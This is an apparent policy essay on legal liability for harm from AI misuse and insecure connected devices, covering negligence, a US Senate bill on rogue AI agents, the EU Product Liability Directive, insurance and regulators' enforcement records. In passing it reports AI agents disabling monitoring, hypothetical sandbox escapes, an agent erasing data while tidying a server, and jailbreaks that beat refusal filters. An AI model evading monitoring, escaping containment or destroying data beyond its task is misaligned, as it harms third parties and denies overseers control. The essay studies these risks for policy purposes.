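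An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious weakness that would cost outsiders $50 million. A $300,000 test would find the weakness if it exists, and the developer could then make a partial fix that halves the loss. A court holds the developer liable 20% of the time without a test report and 80% of the time with one, because the report proves that the developer knew about the weakness and did not fully remove it.

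Without the test, the developer can expect to pay 10% × 20% × $50 million, or $1 million, in damages. With it, the developer pays $300,000 for the test and can expect to pay 10% × 80% × $25 million, or $2 million, in damages. Skipping the test therefore saves the developer $1.3 million, although testing would have reduced outsiders' losses by an average of $2.5 million. The table shows what happens if courts or lawmakers treat testing differently.

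| How the law treats testing | Developer's expected cost without the test | Developer's expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| A test report raises the chance of liability from 20% to 80% | $1.0 million | $2.3 million |
| Failing to test counts as carelessness, so the chance is 80% either way | $4.0 million | $2.3 million |
| Testing and fixing count as care, so the chance is 20% either way | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |
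| The developer pays whether or not it was careless | $5.0 million | $2.8 million |

The second row is the natural reply to Ramakrishnan. Negligence covers what a developer should have known, so a developer can be liable for refusing to look for dangers. Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, and Choi adds that lawsuits make experts explain in court what those practices are. But this reply works best for tests that most developers already run. It is much weaker for new dangers that nobody tests for yet, which are the ones that worry Ramakrishnan most.

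The other two rows would probably need legislation, and van der Merwe and colleagues suggest both. Lawmakers could make investigating and documenting a risk count as evidence of care, although a developer might then run easy tests for show. They could also replace negligence with liability without fault for some risks. A developer would then gain less by hiding what it knew, but might still avoid keeping records that could prove its model was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues also suggest simply requiring developers to investigate and document risks.

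Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules fully solves the problem. He still supports negligence suits, but wants a government body or neutral experts to check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing risks. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting a flaw does not in itself increase a device manufacturer's liability, but this protection is modest because victims can still use the flaw as evidence in other ways.

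California's suit shows the concern is realistic. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another AI company might take that as a reason to publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so publishing less would not necessarily have protected it. The suit is too recent to show how developers will respond.

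### The Hawley-Murphy bill and recklessness

Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable in civil and criminal courts for hacking by those agents, according to a 1 October report (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argue that the bill would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

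When Hawley announced the bill, he said it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is worse than carelessness because a reckless developer knows of a serious danger and goes ahead anyway, while a careless one fails to deal with a danger that a reasonable developer would have noticed. A developer is probably reckless if its tests show that its agents escape from the sandbox in 3 of every 100 runs and it still connects them to the internet without further protection. A developer that never ran the tests may be merely careless.

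The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Its sponsors do not appear to have explained publicly why they chose recklessness, a standard between carelessness and intent, but the bill's criminal penalties may be the reason. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, according to 葉, and lawmakers are usually reluctant to imprison people for carelessness alone. Requiring intent would defeat the bill's purpose, because nobody intends an agent to go rogue. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September, warned that the need to prove intent can limit existing hacking law.

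The existing Act may provide another reason. It lets victims of hacking sue, but not over the negligent design of hardware or software. A company that Mirai attacked could not have used the Act to sue a camera manufacturer for negligent design. A bill that covers only reckless design would leave this protection in place for designs that were merely negligent.

Hawley has supported a lower standard where prison was not at stake. In 2025, he and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing a product, according to the text on congress.wiki.

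Accounts of the new bill differ on how strict it is. In 葉's summary, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This standard is much closer to negligence than to recklessness. Most developers of capable coding agents should know that their agents can hack, so the outcome would usually depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

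Requiring a victim to prove that the developer knew of the danger discourages testing, because a developer can protect itself by not finding out. A "should have known" standard removes much of the advantage of not knowing, as "ought to know" does in the UK importer's duty.

Either version would cover only part of the harm that AI models do to third parties. Either could help a company that criminals used an AI agent to hack, as in the ShinyHunters thefts, if the developer's conduct was bad enough. Neither would help the people deceived on the dating apps, because nobody hacked them.

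Other proposals are broader. In October 2026, Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, published a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A month earlier, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Negligence is mostly state law, so the wording of that override could decide whether victims gain a new claim or lose an existing one.

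## Making the producer liable without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless, so a company may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. European countries have applied a version of strict liability to defective goods since the 1980s. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces those rules and extends them to software.

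The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the law covers, and that the defect caused it. But they don't need a contract with the manufacturer, so a bystander can claim on the same terms as a buyer.

### Hosted models, information and the start date

The Directive treats software as a product whether it is stored on a camera's chip or used over the internet, and it counts the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer. The new rules therefore cover a chatbot that runs on its provider's servers, although the Cyber Resilience Act usually excludes such software.

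The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that information is not a product, so a newspaper is not a defective product because it contains wrong advice. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on a painful joint for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a bad skin reaction. An AI developer could argue that a harmful answer is also just information. That argument is plausible when a model gives a criminal written advice, but much less so when an AI agent runs the commands itself.

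The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, gives 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a later correction moved the date by a day. Cameras already on the market stay under the old rules, and lawyers disagreed about whether the old rules covered software. A hosted model launched earlier can still come under the new rules, because an update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product on the day of the change.

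The Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five showed no public sign of progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the official gazette published the law on 27 October, but that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim may have to rely on the older national law.

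### Security weaknesses and missing updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and any safety rules that apply to it. A weakness that lets attackers in can by itself make a product defective.

If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. A camera sold in 2028 with a shared password would almost certainly break the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's duty to minimise harm to other people's devices and networks should help a bystander show that the Act was meant to protect outsiders too.

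A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety and it still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. The manufacturer can therefore be liable for harm caused by a missing update, even though the Directive does not require anyone to issue one.

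This could expose manufacturers to claims after the support period ends. In the earlier example, a company put 10,000 cameras on the market in January 2028, stopped supporting them in January 2033 and had no duty to fix the flaw that a botnet exploited in 2034. Victims can sue until ten years after a product goes on the market, here until January 2038, and the Directive has no provision ending the manufacturer's control when support ends. A victim could argue that the company had already written a patch for its newer cameras and could have sent it to the older ones. The company would reply that nobody is entitled to expect updates after a published end date. Courts have not yet had to decide this question.

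If the manufacturer supplies an update and the owner does not install it, the manufacturer is not liable for the missing update, which leaves a bystander to bear the loss caused by the owner's neglect. The bystander could still argue that a camera sold to ordinary households should have installed its updates automatically.

### Evidence and presumptions

A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile scattered records into a new document, so an AI provider might have to present its filter logs and account records in a form a judge can understand. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

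Disclosure helps only victims who have found somebody to sue, which is often hard after AI misuse. The three-year time limit partly allows for this, because it starts only when the victim knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the ten-year limit runs regardless of what the victim knows.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In a technically complex case, a victim who would find proof excessively difficult needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The EU's lawmakers gave machine learning as an example of such complexity. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this threshold, according to Reed Smith, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows that. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

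The effect could be large in either direction. In the earlier example, all 20 victims lost in negligence because a filter would have prevented only 5 of the 20 intrusions. Suppose instead that each intrusion injured one person, who lost $200,000, and that a court considers the model defective without the filter. If the court presumes causation in all 20 cases and the provider cannot rebut it, the provider pays $4 million, although the filter would have prevented only $1 million of the harm. If the provider can prove that three quarters of the injuries would have happened anyway, it may defeat all 20 claims and pay nothing. Giving each victim a quarter of their loss would produce the right total, but the Directive has no such rule.

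### When a criminal exploits the defect

The Directive helps third-party victims most by not reducing the manufacturer's liability when a defect and somebody else's act together cause the damage. The European Union gives the example of a third party who exploits a product's security weakness. In negligence, the manufacturer could try to use that crime to reduce what it owes. Under the Directive, only the victim's own fault can reduce it, and a bystander cannot be blamed for failing to change a password or install an update.

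The defect must still be a cause of the damage. A manufacturer whose cameras made up 5% of a botnet can argue, as before, that the attack would have succeeded without them. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, but a court must first find that each contributed to it.

The victim can also claim against other companies. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A shop becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. For a product like the unbranded GPS tracker on Walmart's website, a claim against the shop could be the only way to get compensation.

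### Three victims of one attack

Suppose criminals break into a data centre in an EU country and run a program that erases its servers. A hospital there loses access to its records, and a patient receives a drug she is allergic to. Treatment and missed work cost her €40,000. A man loses family photographs he had stored on another server and pays a specialist €1,000 to recover them. An online shop is closed for a week and loses €90,000 in sales.

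In one version, the criminals got in through a security camera at the data centre. The camera was sold in 2028, and its manufacturer had given every unit the same password. In the other, there was no camera, and they used a hosted AI model to find a way in and write the erasing program.

| Victim | Loss | If the criminals used the camera | If the criminals used the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | €40,000 | Strong claim against the camera's manufacturer | Claim only if the model was defective |
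| The man with the photographs | €1,000 | Strong claim against the camera's manufacturer | Claim only if the model was defective |
| The online shop | €90,000 | No claim | No claim |

The patient can claim because the Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and resulting losses such as lost wages. Whether she gets anything for pain and suffering depends on national law. The data centre may have been careless to put a camera on the same network as its servers, but that does not reduce her claim against the camera's manufacturer.

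The man can claim because the Directive now covers destroyed data. If he could have downloaded the photographs again at no cost, he would normally have no loss to claim. He would also get nothing for any files he used for work, even if he also used them privately. The Directive is less strict about physical property and covers a laptop used for both work and leisure.

The shop has no claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can claim and lost sales are a pure economic loss, which the Directive doesn't cover. A self-employed trader is a natural person but still couldn't recover lost sales. The shop would have to sue for negligence instead, with the difficulties already described. The three victims lost €131,000 between them, of which the Directive covers at most €41,000, or 31%.

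Many actual victims of AI misuse are in the same position as the shop. The people deceived on the dating apps lost money, so they could claim only if the deception also caused a medically recognised illness. The airline passengers had their records copied, which the Directive treats differently from destroying them, although data protection law may help those passengers.

### Is a model defective if it did what a criminal asked?

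A camera with a shared password lets in people its owner wants to keep out, whereas a model that writes a destructive program does what its user asked. The rule on third parties only prevents a crime from reducing the producer's liability once the victim has proved a defect. It does not settle whether such a model is defective.

The text gives providers some support. It counts foreseeable misuse in judging safety, but its examples are a machine operator losing concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. It also describes foreseeable use as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which would exclude a criminal's request. But that description appears in a passage about obvious malfunctions, such as an exploding bottle. The main test for defects has no such limit. It requires courts to consider all the circumstances, so a court could take into account that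 criminals were bound to try to misuse the product.

The patient would have the strongest claim if a safeguard had failed. Suppose the provider normally blocks requests for programs that erase other people's servers, but a faulty update switches off the filter and the criminals then get their program by asking for it plainly. The provider's own update created the defect, so the provider cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after launch. Strict liability would help the patient more than negligence here, because the provider would probably have to pay even if it had tested the update carefully.

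Her claim is weaker if the filter was working and the criminals got past it on their sixtieth attempt, because the public is not entitled to expect a filter that nobody can beat. The claim is stronger again if somebody had reported the same jailbreak in March and the provider had done nothing by June. The flaw would then resemble a known weakness in a camera that the manufacturer could have patched but did not.

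A provider might also sell a filter separately for other companies to put in front of their models. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with the Directive's example of a smoke alarm, courts must take into account any failure to do so. A separate filter fits that description much better than a general-purpose model does, and its manufacturer could be liable alongside the company that built it into a product.

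Now suppose that no safeguard failed. The criminals asked the model to translate a ransom note and repair an ordinary program for copying files, and it did both well. It used only abilities that everybody wants it to have, so it is no more defective than a kitchen knife that someone uses to cut another person.

A model that never had a safeguard against writing destructive programs is harder to judge. If only a failed safeguard counted as a defect, a developer could protect itself from liability by not installing any. The Directive avoids this in principle, because the court asks what safety the public is entitled to expect rather than what the developer promised. But nobody yet knows what the public is entitled to expect of a general-purpose model. The patient could not win just by showing that a rival's model would have refused to write the program, because a better product on the market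 does not by itself prove a defect.

To decide whether a misused model was defective, a court would probably look at what other developers do, what a safeguard would have cost and what honest users would have lost from it. It would ask largely the same questions in a negligence case, so removing the need to prove fault helps less with misuse than it first appears.

The Directive deals more clearly with harm that nobody asked the product to cause. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. If an agent on the EU market erased the man's photographs while tidying up a server, he would have a good claim, but Hugging Face would not, because it is a company. A model that harms people during internal testing may also fall outside the rules if the developer has neither put it on the market nor used it commercially in the EU. *Is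 Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that harm during testing is part of the current European debate about liability.

Developers have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the developer knew, so a developer gains nothing under this defence by failing to test. Most of the countries whose drafts Covington (2025) compared will keep the defence, but Finland's draft leaves it out. If that draft becomes law, a developer could be liable in Finland, but not in Germany, for a jailbreak that no expert could have found.

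### Open-weight models and the free-software exclusion

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible, rather than the volunteers who wrote the software. A university that published an open-weight model for research would probably be exempt, provided the model's licence lets anyone use, change and share it.

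A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers is less likely to qualify, because the Directive also covers products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business. A court would have to decide whether a file containing only a model's parameters is software or information. The Directive mentions AI systems but not models, and it excludes "the mere source code of software".

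Even if the developer is covered, somebody may have changed the model before the attack. A person who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's liability. Someone who removes a model's refusals and shares the result as a hobby has not supplied it commercially, so the victim cannot use the Directive against that person. To hold the developer liable instead, the victim would have to show that the original model was already defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove.

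The definition of a substantial modification also works against a careful developer. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that tested its model with the refusals removed and recorded the result has foreseen that change, so a commercial reseller that removed the refusals could argue that its modification was not substantial. Lawmakers who want developers to run such tests should close this gap.

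### Proposals for stricter liability

Some lawyers would go further and make AI developers pay without proof of a defect. Gabriel Weil, a US law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts already apply strict liability to such activities. The usual example is blasting, where a company must pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it took every precaution.

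A court in a negligence case can consider only the precautions that someone thinks to raise and can explain to it. A developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of, and less reason to avoid testing. Paul Ohm made a more modest argument in the same direction when he warned the Senate that the need to prove intent limits hacking law. His argument supports dropping the need to prove intent, but not necessarily the need to prove carelessness or a defect.

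Weil also deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for, by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that the developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, but the developer can expect to pay only $1 million of it. Suppose the same flaw also creates a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident costing $10 million. To make the developer face the missing $99 million, a court would have to add

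$99 million ÷ 0.01 = $9.9 billion

to the damages for the minor accident. The developer would then take the catastrophe seriously while somebody is still around to sue it. But if the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million, the right sum is $99 million, a hundred times less. No judge or jury could reliably tell those cases apart, and people who study these risks would disagree as well.

The main objection to liability without fault for ordinary misuse is that honest users would pay for crimes the developer had no good way to prevent. In the earlier example, 20 intrusions a year cost outsiders $4 million, and the provider received 10 million requests about breaking into networks. If the provider had to pay for every intrusion, it would need to charge an extra 40 cents a request, and nearly all of that money would come from people who test or defend systems. A developer of a free open-weight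 model has nobody to charge and might stop publishing.

A higher price is not always bad. If a service causes $4 million of harm, its customers should arguably bear that cost rather than the people who were robbed. But security testing also protects outsiders, and the provider cannot charge them for that benefit. A rule that makes the provider pay for harm to outsiders, without rewarding it for helping them, could leave everybody with less protection. This objection is weaker for a tool whose main use is harmful.

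Mark Geistfeld has a different objection to strict liability, which is that it would add to the cost of compensating people through insurance. Many scholars conclude that companies selling AI should pay even without proof of carelessness or a defect, because the opacity of AI systems makes both hard to prove. Geistfeld argues that this reasoning ignores the added insurance cost, according to his abstract in The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms*. His point matters most for harms that victims can insure against cheaply themselves. The shop might buy cover for lost sales, but few people insure themselves against a chatbot helping somebody to attack them.

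### The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have kept the requirement to prove fault, although people often describe it as stricter than the Product Liability Directive. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI systems easier to get. If a victim proved that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

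It had the advantage of covering more victims and more kinds of loss, since companies as well as individuals could have used it for any damage that national negligence law recognised. It might have helped the online shop in a country whose courts compensate lost sales. It would have mattered less to the patient, because she can use the Product Liability Directive. Its presumption mainly covered the link between a company's fault and what the AI produced. In a misuse case, the victim would still have had to prove that the company owed a duty to guard against the criminal.

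The European Parliament chose not to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. In October 2026, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagreed over whether to bring back AI liability rules. A Green member argued for the rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

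The comparison with an exploding charger fits an AI agent that does damage on its own, because nobody intended the harm in either case. It does not fit the dating-app studio, which intended the result. New European rules would add the most if they covered the losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out and stated what a provider must do about customers like that studio.

### Would insurers make developers more careful?

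Supporters of strict liability often expect insurers to do some of a regulator's work. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents wants fewer of them, so it could inspect developers, require safeguards and charge careless ones more.

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of having to pay €50 million to victims. The expected loss is €1 million a year, so the premium will be at least that. A safeguard that costs €300,000 a year would halve the chance. An insurer that can check the safeguard can cut the premium by €500,000, and the developer gains €200,000 by installing it. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge everybody the same, and the developer saves €300,000 by leaving the safeguard out. Insurance can then make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for the accident.

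In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will enforce care in AI, and they base much of that view on the record of cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking. Cyber insurers often relied on questionnaires in which customers described their own defences, and had little good evidence about which defences worked. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers who manage the response to a breach often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case the report ends up in court. That keeps useful information from insurers, and lawsuits create the same problem for safety tests.

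Other accounts also point to insurers' lack of information. Shostack + Friends' *AI Insurance Won't Save You* describes cyber insurers that mispriced policies, and sometimes drained their reserves, because they did not know what led to serious losses. The post also predicts that no customer will ever receive a payout from AI insurance, which is more provocation than forecast. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and it never developed a proper way to verify customers' security.

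CSIS, a US policy institute, reports the same problem with AI. Insurers can't tell which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. A 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, measured generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three and had trouble meeting five more.

The best evidence on the other side is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with helping to make it standard. Insurers probably deserve only part of the credit, because other pressures, including the attacks themselves, also encouraged companies to adopt it. But checking whether a company uses multi-factor authentication is easier than checking whether a model will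 refuse a criminal's next request. An insurer can specify the measure in a contract, and an inspector can confirm that it is in place, much as a shopkeeper can compare the passwords on two cameras.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and consider the worries about insuring AI exaggerated, because existing policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning AI. They expect specialised cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance became a business worth $16.5 billion in the US alone, which is good evidence that insurers can learn to sell cover for a new risk, and so that victims might get paid. But its growth does not show that the customers became more secure.

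A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, from the Institute for Law & AI, treats it as an open question whether insurers will find and spread good safety practices or concentrate on protecting their customers from lawsuits. Its author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, and so has practical knowledge and a commercial interest in the answer.

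Insurers are most likely to help where a developer can show them what it does. The provider of a hosted model could give an insurer records of how quickly it closes fraudulent accounts or deals with reported jailbreaks, and the insurer could reward improvement. Lawmakers could make this easier by requiring developers to carry insurance and share incident data with their insurers. The developer of an open-weight model can show an insurer its tests before release, but neither can see what people later do with copies of the model. No insurer will press a developer to prevent losses that the insurer does not have to pay for. Under the Product Liability Directive, those losses include the shop's lost sales and the money taken from people on the dating apps.

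## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

Where insurers have no reason to check compliance, regulators have to do it. A device regulator can take the manufacturer's word, rely on a recognised standard, send the product to an outside laboratory, or encourage manufacturers to earn a label.

### Four ways to check a device

The UK relies on manufacturers to declare their own compliance. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains that every product must come with a statement of compliance, which can be digital, and that the law does not require independent testing. Versuni, a household-appliance company, declares in its *PSTI Statement of Compliance* that all its connectable products have passwords that are unique or chosen by the user. It promises security updates for at least 60 months after a product's introduction and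 at least 30 months after the last one leaves the factory. A shop can check that such a statement exists, but would have to test the product to find out whether the statement is true.

A recognised standard lets a manufacturer declare that its product meets specific requirements. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, UK authorities can treat a product as compliant if it meets a standard such as ETSI's EN 303 645. This leaves the manufacturer and the regulator less to dispute, but nobody independent has to confirm that the manufacturer followed the standard.

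The EU will require outside assessment of some riskier products when the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies in December 2027, though manufacturers can assess most products themselves. Home routers, security cameras and smart locks are classed as "important" products, which need outside assessment unless the manufacturer follows recognised European specifications or holds a suitable certificate. Firewalls are in a higher class that always needs outside assessment. A European cybersecurity certificate is one way to demonstrate compliance, according to Compliance & Risks' *Product Cybersecurity Regulations in 2026*.

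Under this system, the cameras and routers that Mirai infected would get more scrutiny than a connected light bulb. But a laboratory examines a product at one point in time, and an update can introduce a new flaw a month later.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency introduced a security label with four levels in 2020. For the two lower levels, the manufacturer declares that it meets the requirements, starting with basics such as no shared default password. For the third, a laboratory also analyses the software, and for the fourth, testers try to break in. The label is voluntary for most products, but Wi-Fi routers must reach the lowest level before anyone can sell them. The router requirement is valuable to third parties because a voluntary label works only if buyers will pay for security, and buyers have little reason to pay for security that protects strangers.

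The US Cyber Trust Mark is also voluntary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, paused the programme in June 2025 because of concerns about the Chinese ties of UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen to lead it. Another company that was to help run the label withdrew in August, and Neenan (2026) reports that UL Solutions stepped down on 19 December. On 13 April 2026 the FCC (2026) chose a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, and said it still had to finalise how the programme would work. The US therefore had a label design but no working scheme almost ten years after the attack on Dyn.

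### What the UK regulator found and did

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the PSTI regime. It can order a company to fix a breach, stop selling a product or recall it. According to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), it can also fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues past the payment deadline. The company can appeal, which suspends the order or fine until a tribunal decides.

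OPSS soon found breaches. It assessed 82 products in the year to March 2025, and 75% of those covered by the rules were non-compliant to some degree (OPSS, 2025). It also checked 152 manufacturers' vulnerability disclosure policies and had to advise more than half of those businesses about the requirements.

The 75% figure is alarming but hard to interpret. OPSS did not say how many products broke each rule, so a camera with a shared password and one with no published support period count the same. It may also have chosen products it already suspected. The figure still suggests that a manufacturer's declaration is weak evidence of compliance, at least in a law's first year.

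OPSS responded by notifying the businesses and reminding them of their obligations. In the following year it assessed more than 100 products and checked more than 200 disclosure policies, and said it was "building evidence for future enforcement". Its account of that work includes no failure rate, so it does not show whether compliance improved.

OPSS publishes the notices and penalties it issues. Its three half-yearly lists of actions from October 2024 to March 2026 include nothing about the security of a connected device. Its report on the year to March 2025, which also covers the months before those lists begin, mentions no formal notice or fine for a device either. There is therefore no public sign that OPSS punished anyone under the regime in its first 23 months.

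OPSS has enforced other rules more strictly. It inspected 28 makers of toughened safety glass and issued nine formal notices banning products. It banned one manufacturer's glass on 30 May 2025 and lifted the ban on 3 June, after the manufacturer produced the missing paperwork and showed that it was running the required factory tests. After an OPSS prosecution, a court fined the yacht maker Sunseeker £240,000 for failing to check where its imported timber came from.

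Badly made glass can injure the people underneath it, which may explain some of the difference. The device rules are also new, and the government promised in *Regulations* that enforcement would take account of "the maturity of the legislation". Advice is a sensible first step when many companies have misunderstood a law. But the glass case shows how quickly a formal notice can work. If a manufacturer ignores its advice, OPSS could issue a notice instead of going straight to a large fine.

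### California and the FTC's three cases

Only California's attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce SB 327, the state's law on connected devices. Victims cannot sue under it, and it sets no fine. No enforcement case is widely known, although a city or county lawyer could have settled one without much publicity.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a longer record. It began without any law on connected devices, by enforcing a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2013 it accused TRENDnet of advertising home cameras as secure when a software fault let strangers watch the footage. A hacker had posted links to live feeds from nearly 700 cameras, some showing sleeping babies. TRENDnet settled and agreed to set up a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

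In 2016 the FTC settled a similar case with ASUS, whose routers all came with the username "admin" and the password "admin". Attackers had used weaknesses in the routers to reach more than 12,900 storage devices that customers had connected to them. ASUS also accepted 20 years of outside assessments.

D-Link contested the lawsuit that the FTC filed against it in January 2017, less than three months after the attack on Dyn. The FTC alleged that D-Link's cameras had a built-in login, with "guest" as both username and password, and that its routers had well-known flaws. One claim was that this poor security was unfair to consumers, and the other five were that D-Link had misled them.

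To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. In September 2017 Judge James Donato dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified a single person whose data or camera had been accessed. Without such facts, he considered the injury only a possibility. He also dismissed two of the deception claims and let the other three go ahead.

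Donato suggested that the FTC might have had a better unfairness claim if it had argued that buyers paid for security they did not receive. That argument would help customers who had believed D-Link's advertising, but not a company like Dyn, which had never bought a D-Link camera.

In its 2019 settlement, D-Link agreed to improve its software security and accept outside assessments for ten years. The settlement let the FTC approve the assessor, who had to look for evidence instead of relying on what managers said. None of the three companies paid a fine, because the FTC normally cannot impose one for a first breach of the general ban. It can seek a penalty if a company later breaks the settlement.

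The FTC's cases made three manufacturers change how they worked, which is more than the public record shows for SB 327. But each case depended largely on what the company had told its customers, so a manufacturer that promised nothing about security would have been harder to accuse of deception.

### Maximum fines and actual fines

| Rules | Maximum fine | Fines so far |
|---|---|---|
| PSTI regime | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, plus £20,000 a day | None in the published record to March 2026 |
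| Cyber Resilience Act | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches | Most duties have not started |
| California's SB 327 | The law states no amount | No widely known case |
| FTC's general powers | Normally nothing for a first breach, then more than $50,000 for each breach of an order | None in the TRENDnet, ASUS and D-Link settlements |

A large maximum fine has little effect if companies do not expect to pay it. Suppose a manufacturer saves £40,000 by giving all its cameras the same password, and the regulator checks 100 of the 10,000 products on the market each year, so the manufacturer has a 1% chance of being checked. If every failed check led to a £10 million fine, the expected loss would be £100,000, and it would be cheaper to comply. If only one failed check in 20 led to that fine, the expected loss would be £5,000, and the manufacturer would save money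 by breaking the rule.

If a regulator always responds to a breach with a reminder first, the manufacturer can wait for the reminder before fixing the problem. It risks no penalty by waiting, while any attack in the meantime harms outsiders. Many manufacturers comply anyway because they worry about their reputation and about shops refusing their products. A smaller fine that companies expect to pay would probably deter more breaches than a huge one that has never been imposed.

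### Refusing to authorise foreign-made routers

The US tried a much blunter method on 23 March 2026, when the FCC stopped authorising new models of foreign-produced consumer routers, as Baker McKenzie explains. Almost every wireless device needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell it. A router counts as foreign-produced if any major stage of production, including design, took place abroad, even if final assembly was in the US.

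The government's reasons were a risk to the supply chain and the risk that attackers would use the routers to disrupt essential services. It cited the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon hacking campaigns. A manufacturer can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption, which can cover several models. The application includes questions about the manufacturer's owners, components and plans to move production to the US.

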